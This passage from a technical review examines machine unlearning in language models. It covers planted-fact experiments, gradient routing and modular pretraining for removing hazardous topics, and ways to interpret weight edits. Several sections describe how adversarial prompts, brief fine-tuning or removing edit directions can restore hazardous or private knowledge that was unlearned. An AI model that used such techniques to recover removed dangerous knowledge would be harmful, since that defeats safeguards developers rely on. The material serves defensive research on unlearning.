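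These losses may not push the planted vectors back to their old values, in which case knowing the site couldn't help much. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a far more detailed target on the Llama model, training the output of every feed-forward layer to match that of the retrained reference. The random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted ones.

The toy layer suggests how this is possible, since a change to neuron 2 could cancel the fact in neuron 1. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and some outside the planted set will respond to the forgotten authors' names. Training can make many small changes to these neurons that together cancel the planted knowledge with few side effects.

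But this also means that the random edit did not change any of the planted vectors. They still held the information about the 20 authors, and the edit worked only by counteracting them. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their equal scores show only that the two edits behaved alike immediately after unlearning. We don't know whether they would continue to do so.

They also compared randomly chosen value vectors with those chosen by three published localisation methods, this time in models that had learned all of TOFU without restriction. The methods chose vectors by activation, by estimated influence (WAGLE), or by comparing gradients on the forget and retain sets (MemFlex). With NPO on 10 per cent of the vectors, random choice had the largest area in both models.

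| How the vectors were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

WAGLE was ahead on the area by 0.005 in each of two variants, but its forget quality was lower in both. It was designed for single weights, and when Lee's group tested it that way, random choice was again slightly better.

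Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each edit had removed nearly all the forget set. On the Llama model, random vectors needed a rate six times as high as vectors chosen by activation or WAGLE. The localisation methods therefore probably found vectors with more influence on the forgotten answers, but these vectors must have had at least as much influence on the answers the model was supposed to keep.

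### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted personal data in individual weights instead of whole value vectors. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of the network. Text about a person could change only the weights given to that person's group. The researchers mixed this text with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could change every weight, so the model kept its general abilities. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three contained the people to retain.

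The researchers built two models, with one billion and seven billion weights. Both learned enough email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers for testing, and the researchers kept only the people whose details the model could recite.

To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the planted sites, the researchers scored each weight by how it changed and computed an AUC for how well the scores separated the forget groups' sites from the other weights. They tried several scores, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the planting, and reported whichever was most favourable to the method.

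They tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a method derived from ROME and designed to leave other facts unchanged. For comparison, they also used privileged information about the true sites to apply gradient difference only there. The table gives the results for email addresses, with the smaller model first.

| Method | Forget answers recalled, % | Retain answers recalled, % | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
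|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2, 37.1 | 58.8, 69.2 | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8, 1.6 | 98.0, 100.0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7, 9.8 | 100.0, 100.0 | −1.8, −28.8 | 0.515, 0.512 |
| Gradient difference at the true sites | 1.6, 1.6 | 100.0, 100.0 | −1.2, −1.5 | 0.915, 0.911 |

Recall here means exact memorisation. SimNPO removed most of the addresses, but its edits fell on the planted weights barely more often than chance (AUC between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of data and both models). In the larger model, MemFlex looks as good as the privileged edit, but it reduced the probability of the retained answers to almost zero, whereas that probability was 99.9 per cent after the privileged edit.

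The AUCs near 0.5 are weaker evidence against localisation than they seem. The sites are scattered at random, so about 15 per cent of the weights in any neuron belong to the forget groups, and a method that selects whole neurons or modules can't separate those weights from their neighbours. Boglioni's group also expected SimNPO to score poorly, because many different edits can satisfy its loss. The privileged edit's AUC of 0.915 is about what one would get if 17 per cent of the weights it was allowed to change had not changed.

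The researchers then tested whether the data would resurface. They trained each unlearned model a little more on questions about other people, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. Email addresses leaked for a large share of people with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, for fewer with SimNPO, and for the fewest with the privileged edit. SimNPO and the privileged edit were equally resistant to leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex leaked heavily elsewhere, but no phone numbers leaked from the larger model when it was used.

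Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But their comparison of SimNPO with the privileged edit changes both the forget loss and which weights can change. They did not run gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size or on the whole network, either of which could show whether the edit's location was responsible for the added robustness. Restricting an edit to any 15 per cent of the weights might protect general ability, and Lee's random vectors show that an arbitrary site can be enough for forgetting.

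Email addresses are more predictable than numbers, since a model can often guess an address from a name, and 200 attempts allow many guesses. The privileged edit's advantage over SimNPO disappeared for numbers, where a correct answer is much less likely to be a guess. The extra training changed only the last two layers, so a stronger attack might bring back more of the data.

### Facts in an adapter or in the main weights

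In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted some invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B's own weights and others in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to the original matrices. A localisation score distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.981 and pointed in the right direction in 17 of 18 matched pairs.

They then unlearned each of 36 facts with NPO, once by changing the adapter and once by changing the main weights, with about six million editable weights in each case. Editing the place where the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the 36 facts. They present this as evidence that accurately locating a fact doesn't identify the best place to edit.

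However, the figure of 17 is almost inevitable, because editing the adapter was better for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were stored in the adapter and half in the main weights, a rule that always edits the storage site would choose each 18 times. Even with a perfect locator, it would be right only 17 or 19 times, depending on where the one exception was stored. The experiment shows that the type of weight mattered far more than the storage site, perhaps because adapters are easier to train with NPO. This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to edit wherever a locator points, but the experiment doesn't show whether the storage site matters among weights of the same type.

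Other experiments in the same paper address that question more directly. Qian and colleagues applied the same forget loss to value vectors chosen by several methods and to vectors chosen at random. They scored each choice as the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other abilities. The table gives each method's score minus the score for random choice. "Storage score" is only the researchers' estimate of where the content lies.

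| How the vectors were chosen | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage score | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| WAGLE | −0.13 | −0.29 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MemFlex | −0.09 | −0.20 | +1.27 | +0.71 |

The signs of the results can be compared between the two benchmarks, but the sizes can't. On TOFU, random choice beat seven of the nine other methods under both losses, which agrees with Lee's results. On LACUNA's larger model, random choice ranked last or second to last.

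LACUNA's planted weights are spread so evenly across value vectors that choosing particular vectors can hardly target them. A value vector in this model has about 4,000 weights. If 15 per cent of all weights are planted sites, the share in a single vector typically differs from 15 per cent by only about half a percentage point. The success of some methods therefore does not show that localisation works when knowledge has a definite site. Those methods must have found something other than a concentration of planted sites, perhaps neurons that respond strongly to questions about personal data.

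The best choice of vectors also depended on the forget loss. Qian's group developed a score that uses gradients to predict how much updating each vector would help forgetting and how much other damage it would do. The sets it chose for NPO and SimNPO to forget the same TOFU content shared only about a quarter of their vectors. Where knowledge is stored can't depend on which loss someone applies later, so no map of storage could have produced both sets. On TOFU, though, the score beat random choice by less than 0.01 under either loss, so even tailoring the choice to the update made little difference there.

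### Whether the three studies conflict

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues | Qian and colleagues, planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted site | 10% of value vectors | 5% of single weights for each group | Adapter or main weights |
| Edits compared | Planted vectors and random vectors | True sites and three methods without that information | Adapter and main weights |
| Same forget loss in each edit | Yes | No | Yes |
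| Random site of equal size | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Balance of forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and resurfacing | Forgetting minus damage |
| Further training after unlearning | No | Yes | No |

The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues found that the site makes little difference to the balance of forgetting and retention. Boglioni and colleagues found that knowledge resurfaced least after an edit at the true site, and neither of the other groups measured resurfacing.

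The toy layer shows how two edits could tie on the balance but differ in resurfacing. Suppose a developer cancels Lena Orr's address by changing neuron 2's value vector to (−1, 1), then trains the model on other people's addresses, in which Oslo and Bergen are equally common. Only neuron 2 is active on "Ivo Berg lives in", so training moves its value vector to (0, 0), which favours neither city. On "Lena Orr lives in", the layer now outputs (2, 0) + (0, 0), so Oslo leads by 2 again and the fact has fully returned, although the new text never mentioned her. If the developer had instead deleted neuron 1's value vector, the same training would have changed nothing, because neuron 2 would already have favoured neither city.

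It is not yet known whether this happens in real models. Adding a relearning test to Lee's design would answer the question directly, because the design already compares the true site with a random one under the same loss. One more run in LACUNA could also answer it, using gradient difference to change a random 15 per cent of the weights outside the planted sites. Lee's results suggest that this edit would remove the target knowledge and preserve the rest about as well as the privileged edit. If it also prevented the knowledge from resurfacing equally well, there would be no reason to target the edit precisely.

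Until someone runs such a test, Lee's study provides the best evidence on the immediate effects of an edit, because it has the right control. LACUNA's evidence on resurfacing is suggestive but confounded.

### Whether planted facts resemble ordinary ones

Experimenters know where planted knowledge is stored because they restricted where the model could learn it, but this restriction can weaken learning. In LACUNA, sites of 1 or 2 per cent were too small for either model to memorise the data usefully. At 5 per cent, both models still memorised less than when training could change every weight. Lee's group chose 10 per cent partly because learning then worked about as well as it did in unrestricted training. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained without restrictions.

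Choosing the sites at random also differs from ordinary training, which changes some weights much more than others, depending on how strongly each affects the loss. The planted vectors therefore begin with no special relationship to the content, and a random set elsewhere is just as well placed to counteract it. In an ordinary model, the weights that learned a fact may also have the most influence on it, and the choice of site could then matter more. It could also matter less, if those weights affect so much else that editing them causes damage. The poor results of localisation methods on ordinary TOFU models fit the second possibility better, but those methods may have missed the true site.

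Even a planted fact isn't stored entirely in the weights chosen to hold it. The frozen weights still have to recognise the person's name and carry the result to the right place. The experimenters know which weights changed during learning, but the model may need many others to recall the fact. This is clearer with long passages, because *Guess or Recall?* describes verbatim memory of a paragraph as spread over many triggers and tied to the model's general command of language, so it may not be confined to any small set of weights. Phone numbers and invented biographies are probably the most favourable cases for planting.

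Deeb and Roger found that recently fine-tuned birthdays were easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. The information about authors that Lee planted was also added late, by fine-tuning. LACUNA is somewhat closer to pretraining because its models learned the personal data alongside billions of tokens of ordinary text, but they had already finished most of their training by then.

### Choosing the site during pretraining

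If training can put content in chosen weights, a developer could do so deliberately and delete those weights later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed this as a way to remove dangerous skills. Their method controls which parts of the network each piece of text can change. It does so by blocking gradients at selected activations. If $a$ is an activation and $m$ is 1 where learning may pass and 0 where it may not, the network uses

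$$a' = m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The output is therefore the same as usual, and only the learning changes.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then trained it briefly on two biology documents to test how easily the knowledge returned. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The biology figure was 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those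 words.

Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Once some neurons handle part of a topic, they also help to predict related unlabelled text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the topic. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the internal state, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

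Absorption matters because labels are never complete. The group tried to remove the ability to write about forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When they had labelled every relevant story, filtering those stories out of the training data removed the ability most robustly. When some labels were missing, routing did better than filtering, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

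Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve one of 32 attention heads and a small number of feed-forward neurons in each block for the unwanted topic, and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but can change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
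- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. To measure how much unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights, they trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted topic and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

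They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia and counted how many steps of further training it needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology.

| How biology was removed | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
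| Reserved weights, then deletion | 350 |

This is the strongest evidence that deletion at a known site can amount to removal, since relearning took as long as it did for the filtered models, which had hardly seen the topic and are nearly equivalent to models retrained without it. Part of the advantage over the weaker filter may come from general damage, because routing reduced general ability as much as training with 5 to 6 per cent less compute would. When Shilov's group compared the routed model with a less trained filtered model of similar general ability, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages. The gap between either of them and RMU is far too large for general damage to explain.

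The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over planted facts, though, because it applied RMU to an ordinary model but deleted the reserved weights from a model that had been trained throughout to work without them. A direct test would apply RMU to the routed model before deletion and compare how fast biology knowledge returned. The models were also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills, so Shilov and colleagues relied on prediction error.

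*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to five billion weights. The method adds a small separate module to each feed-forward layer for each sensitive topic, and the developer can switch each module on or off. A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off gave results close to those of a model trained on data with that topic filtered out, and the results stayed close as the models grew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of the missing topic. The modular model resisted relearning the topic about as well as the filtered model, and much better than models that had the topic unlearned after training. The researchers note that a determined attacker with more data could partly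 restore the skill, as with filtering.

The separation didn't have to be strict. In the 800-million-weight model, half the batches on sensitive topics also updated the shared weights. This adds to the evidence from ablation studies on Xu's point about specialised neurons. Those studies suggest that neurons in ordinary models specialise only loosely, but a developer can make them specialise much more by controlling which training data updates them.

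However, the developer must choose the topics before pretraining. This is feasible for virology or cybersecurity, and Boglioni and colleagues recommend something similar for sensitive personal data. But a model can't have a separate module for every person who might ask for deletion. People would have to share modules, and deleting a module to meet one person's request would also remove information about everyone else who shared it.

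## Reading the weight change itself

A developer who did not reserve weights for a topic in advance can still compare the model before and after unlearning. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight edit, which records every change the method made. But the edit is billions of numbers, most of them tiny, and Xu's third complaint was that nobody could interpret them. Researchers have since tried several ways of interpreting edits. They all assume something about how models store content, so an interpretation is most convincing when it predicts behaviour the researchers had not already seen.

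### Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary

Value vectors are the easiest weights to read. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final state by a matrix $E$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. A feed-forward neuron adds a multiple of its value vector $v$ to the state, so $Ev$ shows which tokens' scores the neuron would raise if later layers did not change its contribution.

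Suppose the state has two dimensions and $v=(3,1)$.

| Token | Row of $E$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Norway | (0.9, 0.2) | 2.9 |
| Bergen | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| banana | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 |

A reader would guess from the top three tokens that this neuron promotes Norwegian places. Such guesses are more reliable for neurons near the top of the network, because fewer layers remain to alter the state.

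Hong, Yu and colleagues used this projection to build the ConceptVectors benchmark. They introduced it in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), whose final version appeared as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025). They searched the 352,256 value vectors in each of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. After discarding 30 per cent by a simple score, they had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, then checked the best candidates by hand. One vector in layer 20 of Llama, for example, had "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand" among its top tokens.

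To test whether these vectors mattered, they added random noise to each one and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept and left the other answers much the same. This left 285 vectors, about one in 2,500 of the original set.

They then unlearned each concept with existing methods and compared its vector before and after. The table gives results for Llama. Overlap is the number of tokens in both top-200 lists divided by the number in at least one. The last two columns show how closely the model's answers match those it gave before unlearning, where 1 means no change.

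| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Length of the change | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT (rewrites feed-forward weights in four layers) | 0.725 | 0.398 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Noise in the concept vector, then gradient ascent on it alone | 0.022 | 6.429 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

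An overlap of 0.988 means that only about one of the 200 tokens changed. Gradient difference and NPO greatly changed the model's answers but barely changed the concept vectors. This was still true when NPO could change only value vectors. Damaging the concept's single vector, less than 0.001 per cent of the weights, greatly changed the answers, whereas damaging another concept's vector barely affected them.

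The direct ablation is harder to interpret than it looks because it added noise to the neuron's vector instead of silencing the neuron. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a vector of 4,096 numbers has a length of about 6.4. The similarity that Hong and colleagues report between the old and new vectors implies that the originals were about 1.2 long. Whenever the damaged neuron was active, it therefore added a random vector more than five times as long as the original, which could drown out information from other neurons. The experiment is good evidence that the neuron is active on its concept and inactive on most others. Setting the vector to zero would better test whether it holds the facts.

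Hong's group also checked the readings against behaviour they had not used to choose the vectors, by attacking unlearned models with adversarial prompts about ten concepts. In Llama, ablation could keep the score for matching the old answers below 0.05 on the target concept and at 0.7 to 0.8 on the others. Most other methods scored over 0.4 higher on the target when they preserved the other answers equally well. In OLMo, the gap was a little over 0.1.

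They also measured the average activation of the concept vectors, which was 2.50 in the original Llama, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after preference training. In the gradient difference model, two adversarial prompts raised it to about 3.1, which they interpret as the prompts undoing the suppression. But the same prompts raised it to between 3.3 and 3.6 in the original model, so the increase is not specific to unlearned content. Prompts in less common languages lowered activation in all three models, perhaps because the models reach the same knowledge through other vectors in those languages.

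ConceptVectors covers only concepts that have one clear vector in a feed-forward layer. It would miss knowledge in attention layers and concepts spread over many vectors, and the researchers acknowledge that unlearning may have removed other traces they did not track. An unchanged vector is still strong evidence that this particular trace remains. In the toy layer, projection would show that zeroing neuron 1's key left the vector favouring Oslo in place.

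### Restoring one part at a time

If value vectors barely change, something else must account for the new answers. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for it by restoring parts of the original model inside the unlearned one, five layers at a time. They used the same two models, ten concepts for each, and two methods, gradient difference and preference training. Their recovery score compares the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens:

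$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{squared difference between restored and original model}}{\text{squared difference between unlearned and original model}}.$$

If restoring a part reduces the average squared difference from 4.0 to 0.8, recovery is 0.8.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 in any layers |
| Output of attention layers | Above 0.3 from the middle layers, above 0.4 from deeper ones |
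| Neuron activations in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Activations and attention output together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

They conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the stored knowledge intact. However, the comparison is uneven, because restoring value vectors puts back weights, while restoring activations puts back the results of a computation. The activations in the last layers reflect what the original model computed in earlier layers, probably including the answer. Copying them into the unlearned model would therefore bring the answer back even if unlearning had erased the fact from an earlier layer. The tiny recovery from value vectors is more informative, but restoring only five layers could understate the effect of an edit spread over all 32.

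Swapping weights for weights avoids the first problem. *Representational Inertia* (2026) swaps whole blocks, each an attention layer with its feed-forward layer, between the original and unlearned models. On WMDP's biology questions, the original model scored 65 per cent and the RMU model scored 30. RMU had edited blocks 6, 7 and 8. Restoring the original block 6 alone raised accuracy to 63 per cent, and restoring block 7 alone raised it to 62.

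Together, these two results are strong evidence of suppression. If RMU had erased the knowledge from block 6, restoring block 7 could not have recovered it, and vice versa. Block 8 stayed edited both times. So none of the three edited blocks can have lost much of the knowledge, and the edit must work by disrupting the state as it passes through them. Putting a single RMU block into the original model did almost nothing, and it took all three to bring accuracy down to 30 per cent.

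SimNPO's edit was much more diffuse. The unlearned model scored 46 per cent, and restoring the best single original block raised that to only 55. The best run of four blocks raised it to 62, and the best run of eight to 64. Putting eight consecutive SimNPO blocks into the original model never brought its score below 57 per cent. A run of several original blocks might itself carry the missing knowledge, so the same argument can't show that SimNPO only suppressed it. A retrained reference would help to settle this, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* includes one for that purpose.

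### Singular values: shrinking and rotating

Projection requires someone to choose a vector first. Singular value decomposition instead finds the main directions of a whole matrix. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Part $i$ takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the parts are ordered by singular value, largest first.

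Take a matrix $W$ and two edited versions of it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_A=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&-0.6\\1.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original matrix $W$ turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0). $W_A$ turns it into (1.1, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction, so this edit shrinks the output. $W_B$ turns it into (2.4, 1.8), which still has length 3 but points in a different direction, so this edit rotates the output. The singular values are 3 and 1 for both $W$ and $W_B$, and 1.1 and 1 for $W_A$.

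One can also decompose the edit itself. The edits $W_A-W$ and $W_B-W$ both have a largest singular value of 1.9, with corresponding input direction (1, 0). These values show which inputs an edit affects most and how strongly. One also needs the output directions, or a comparison of the matrices before and after, to tell whether the edit shrank or rotated those inputs.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared weight matrices before and after editing and unlearning. Their study covers 13 models, with one main method for editing facts (AlphaEdit) and one for unlearning (ReLearn). They report that editing rotates directions and rescales them slightly, while unlearning shrinks some directions sharply. They link the shrinking to their finding that unlearning often fails to spread to related facts.

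Their evidence for shrinking is clearer than their evidence for the contrast between editing and unlearning. They describe the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ as highly similar before and after editing, which means that editing rotated them little, and as less stable after unlearning. On that description, unlearning changed both the strengths and the directions more than editing did, so the two differ in degree.

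Singular directions can also appear to rotate when only their order has changed. If a matrix has singular values of 1.01 and 1 and an edit lowers the first to 0.99, the strongest direction switches to one at right angles to the old one. Large weight matrices have many singular values close together, so this could explain some of the instability. The unlearning in this study was also unusual, because its retain set contained a replacement for the old fact. Luo and colleagues did not test their interpretation, for example by restoring the shrunken singular values and checking whether the facts returned.

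In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed the weight change and tested their interpretation of it on new prompts. From each layer, they took the 20 strongest output directions of the change in the attention output weights, and another 20 for the feed-forward output weights. They recorded how closely the model's state aligned with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any prompt whose alignment fell outside the usual range.

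| Unlearned model | Prompts and replies on the unlearned topic flagged, % | False alarms on ordinary conversations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on altered facts about Harry Potter | 91.0 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 36.2 | 0.7 |
| Circuit breaker (reroutes internal states on harmful content) | 95.4 | 0.9 |

The false alarm rate falls as the number of conversations grows. For each direction, the newest of $n$ similar conversations has a one in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 2.6 per cent for 1,280 directions and 100,000 conversations.

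The method needs no examples of the forgotten topic. Many of the ordinary conversations that aligned most strongly with the Harry Potter model's directions were about Harry Potter. Anyone with both sets of weights may therefore be able to find out what the developer wanted the model to forget, which would be awkward if the subject were a private person. Zhong and Raghunathan also partly reversed the unlearning in some models by removing such directions from the internal state.

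A flag shows that a prompt involves something the edit changed, but it is not evidence that the old knowledge survives. The method found only about a third of the relevant prompts in the RMU model, and it would miss any change outside the strongest directions. *RepSelect* (2026) suggests that these missed changes could matter. It finds that when Llama models read hazardous text, the strongest directions in their internal states carry broad themes shared with retain text, while weaker ones carry details specific to the forget set. If edits have a similar structure, their strongest directions would reveal the topic but not which details were removed.

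### Moving gradually from the old weights to the new

Blending the original and unlearned weights, which Lee and colleagues did to compare methods fairly, can also show how forgetting develops along the edit. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested models at many points on the line from the original weights ($t=0$) to the unlearned ones ($t=1$). For much of the line the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. On MUSE, the model lost its ability to recite passages before its ability to answer questions about them. Word overlap also improved earlier than forget quality. Cheng and Amiri conclude that models first suppress the wording and later forget more deeply.

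A threshold could arise even if the model changed at a steady rate. Suppose Oslo's lead over Bergen falls in a straight line from 2 to −1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The model answers "Oslo" until $t$ reaches two thirds, then switches to "Bergen".

The tests themselves could also produce this order of events. Reciting 50 tokens requires 50 correct choices. If the probability of each falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the probability of a perfect recital drops from 61 to 8 per cent, while a one-token answer is hardly affected. Forget quality is a p-value, which stays near zero until the two models' answers are almost indistinguishable, so it is bound to improve late. The order is therefore compatible with deeper forgetting but doesn't establish it. Relearning tests at several points on the line could establish it, since a model that had lost only the wording should recover faster than one that had forgotten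 more deeply.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, did use blending to make useful predictions. They found that the training loss kept moving in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. The best model often lay between the original and unlearned models. Searching between them was 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient as repeated tuning.

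"Mode connectivity" refers to paths between two trained models. Cheng and Amiri look for a path between two unlearned models on which the loss stays low on the retain set and high on the forget set. A barrier is a stretch of the path where the results are worse than at both ends. For example, if two models recall 20 and 22 per cent of the forget set and a blend of them recalls 30 per cent, the barrier is 8 percentage points.

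Runs that differed only in their random seed were often connected by a path without a barrier, but models along such a path could still differ greatly. Along one path between two RMU models, forgetting and retention stayed nearly constant while MUSE's privacy score varied between −100 and +100. A smooth path can also connect two models that both failed to unlearn well. In TOFU, barriers shrank as the model and the forget set grew, but unlearning also got worse.

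Cheng and Amiri also interpolated between unlearned models and retrained references. For most methods, the forgetting scores showed barriers along the path, even where the two models were equally useful. Only NPO had a smooth connection. They infer that most methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. That inference relies on earlier work linking straight, barrier-free paths to shared mechanisms. By the same rule, gradient ascent would share its way of forgetting with every other method they tested, because its paths to them were smooth on the forget set. This is hard to accept, since gradient ascent usually causes general collapse. Interpolation can show whether two solutions are compatible, but it doesn't identify what either changed.

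### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once, so that someone can compare them. It reads the states $a$ and $a'$ that the original and the edited model produce for the same text, and turns them into a list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. Two decoders, $D$ and $D'$, then rebuild the two states from that list. Training reduces the error

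$$\|a-zD\|^2+\|a'-zD'\|^2 .$$

Each feature $j$ has one vector in each decoder, $d_j$ and $d'_j$. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes comparing their lengths as a typical way to find features that belong to only one of the models. If the vector for a feature about viruses has length 1.0 in the original model and 0.1 in the unlearned one, unlearning has largely suppressed that feature. This method compares the models' internal states, so it shows the effects of a weight edit but not which weights caused them.

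In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to predict the side effects of unlearning. They removed hazardous knowledge from three models with RMU and trained a crosscoder for each on about 200 million tokens of general text. Each crosscoder had roughly 100,000 features, all from layer 14. Another language model described the features and grouped them by subject. The researchers then checked whether the subjects that had changed matched the parts of MMLU where the model had got worse.

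The crosscoder's predictions were 96, 98 and 92 per cent accurate for the three models, compared with 47 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4o, which had to guess the affected subjects from the topic of the unlearning, also did far worse. The researchers labelled the features without looking at MMLU's subjects, so the predictions were tested on behaviour that the method had not seen.

The scoring makes the result less impressive. For unlearning, the paper reports only accuracy. For a related experiment, it also reports precision (the share of flagged subjects that got worse) and recall (the share of worsened subjects that the method flagged). In that experiment, both simple baselines have 100 per cent precision and an accuracy equal to their recall, which is possible only if every subject they were scored on had got worse. A method that flagged everything would then be 100 per cent accurate.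 The crosscoder's accuracy in the same experiment was 92 per cent, but its recall was 63 per cent. Without precision and recall for unlearning, we can't tell how well the crosscoder separates damaged subjects from intact ones.

MMLU also measures the damage poorly. Ko and colleagues found that an RMU model's MMLU score barely changed while its answers to nearby questions became far worse. A crosscoder that correctly detected such damage could therefore score lower when judged against MMLU.

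A crosscoder can only detect changes in features that it has learned. If the general text rarely mentions a topic, the crosscoder may have no feature for it, and it would probably have none for a private person whom a model is asked to forget. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their text may miss changes in specialised subjects and that their findings are correlational. Their crosscoders explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in the models' states, but the effect of a narrow edit could be in the part they did not explain. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the technique to narrow fine-tuning.

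Any feature-based reading also needs a control, because among 100,000 features some will seem relevant by chance. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a good one. It analyzes the 64 features that respond most strongly to forget text compared with retain text, then repeats the analysis on 64 random features and 64 random directions.

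### Splitting the weights into working parts

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. It tries to write them as a sum of parts that each do one job, so that a reader could say which jobs an edit had removed. *AI Engram* (2026) gives a simple formula for dividing a weight matrix $W$ among concepts:

$$W_i = W\,\Sigma_i\Big(\sum_j \Sigma_j\Big)^{\dagger},$$

where $\Sigma_i$ records how the inputs for concept $i$ vary and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. To unlearn a concept, one subtracts its part.

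Suppose inputs about viruses have a variance of 4 along one input direction and 1 along a second, and inputs about cooking have 1 and 4. The formula assigns viruses 80 per cent of the matrix's response to the first direction and 20 per cent of its response to the second. Subtracting the virus part therefore also removes 20 per cent of the response along cooking's main direction. The division depends on which inputs are active, so it has the same weakness as scoring neurons by activity.

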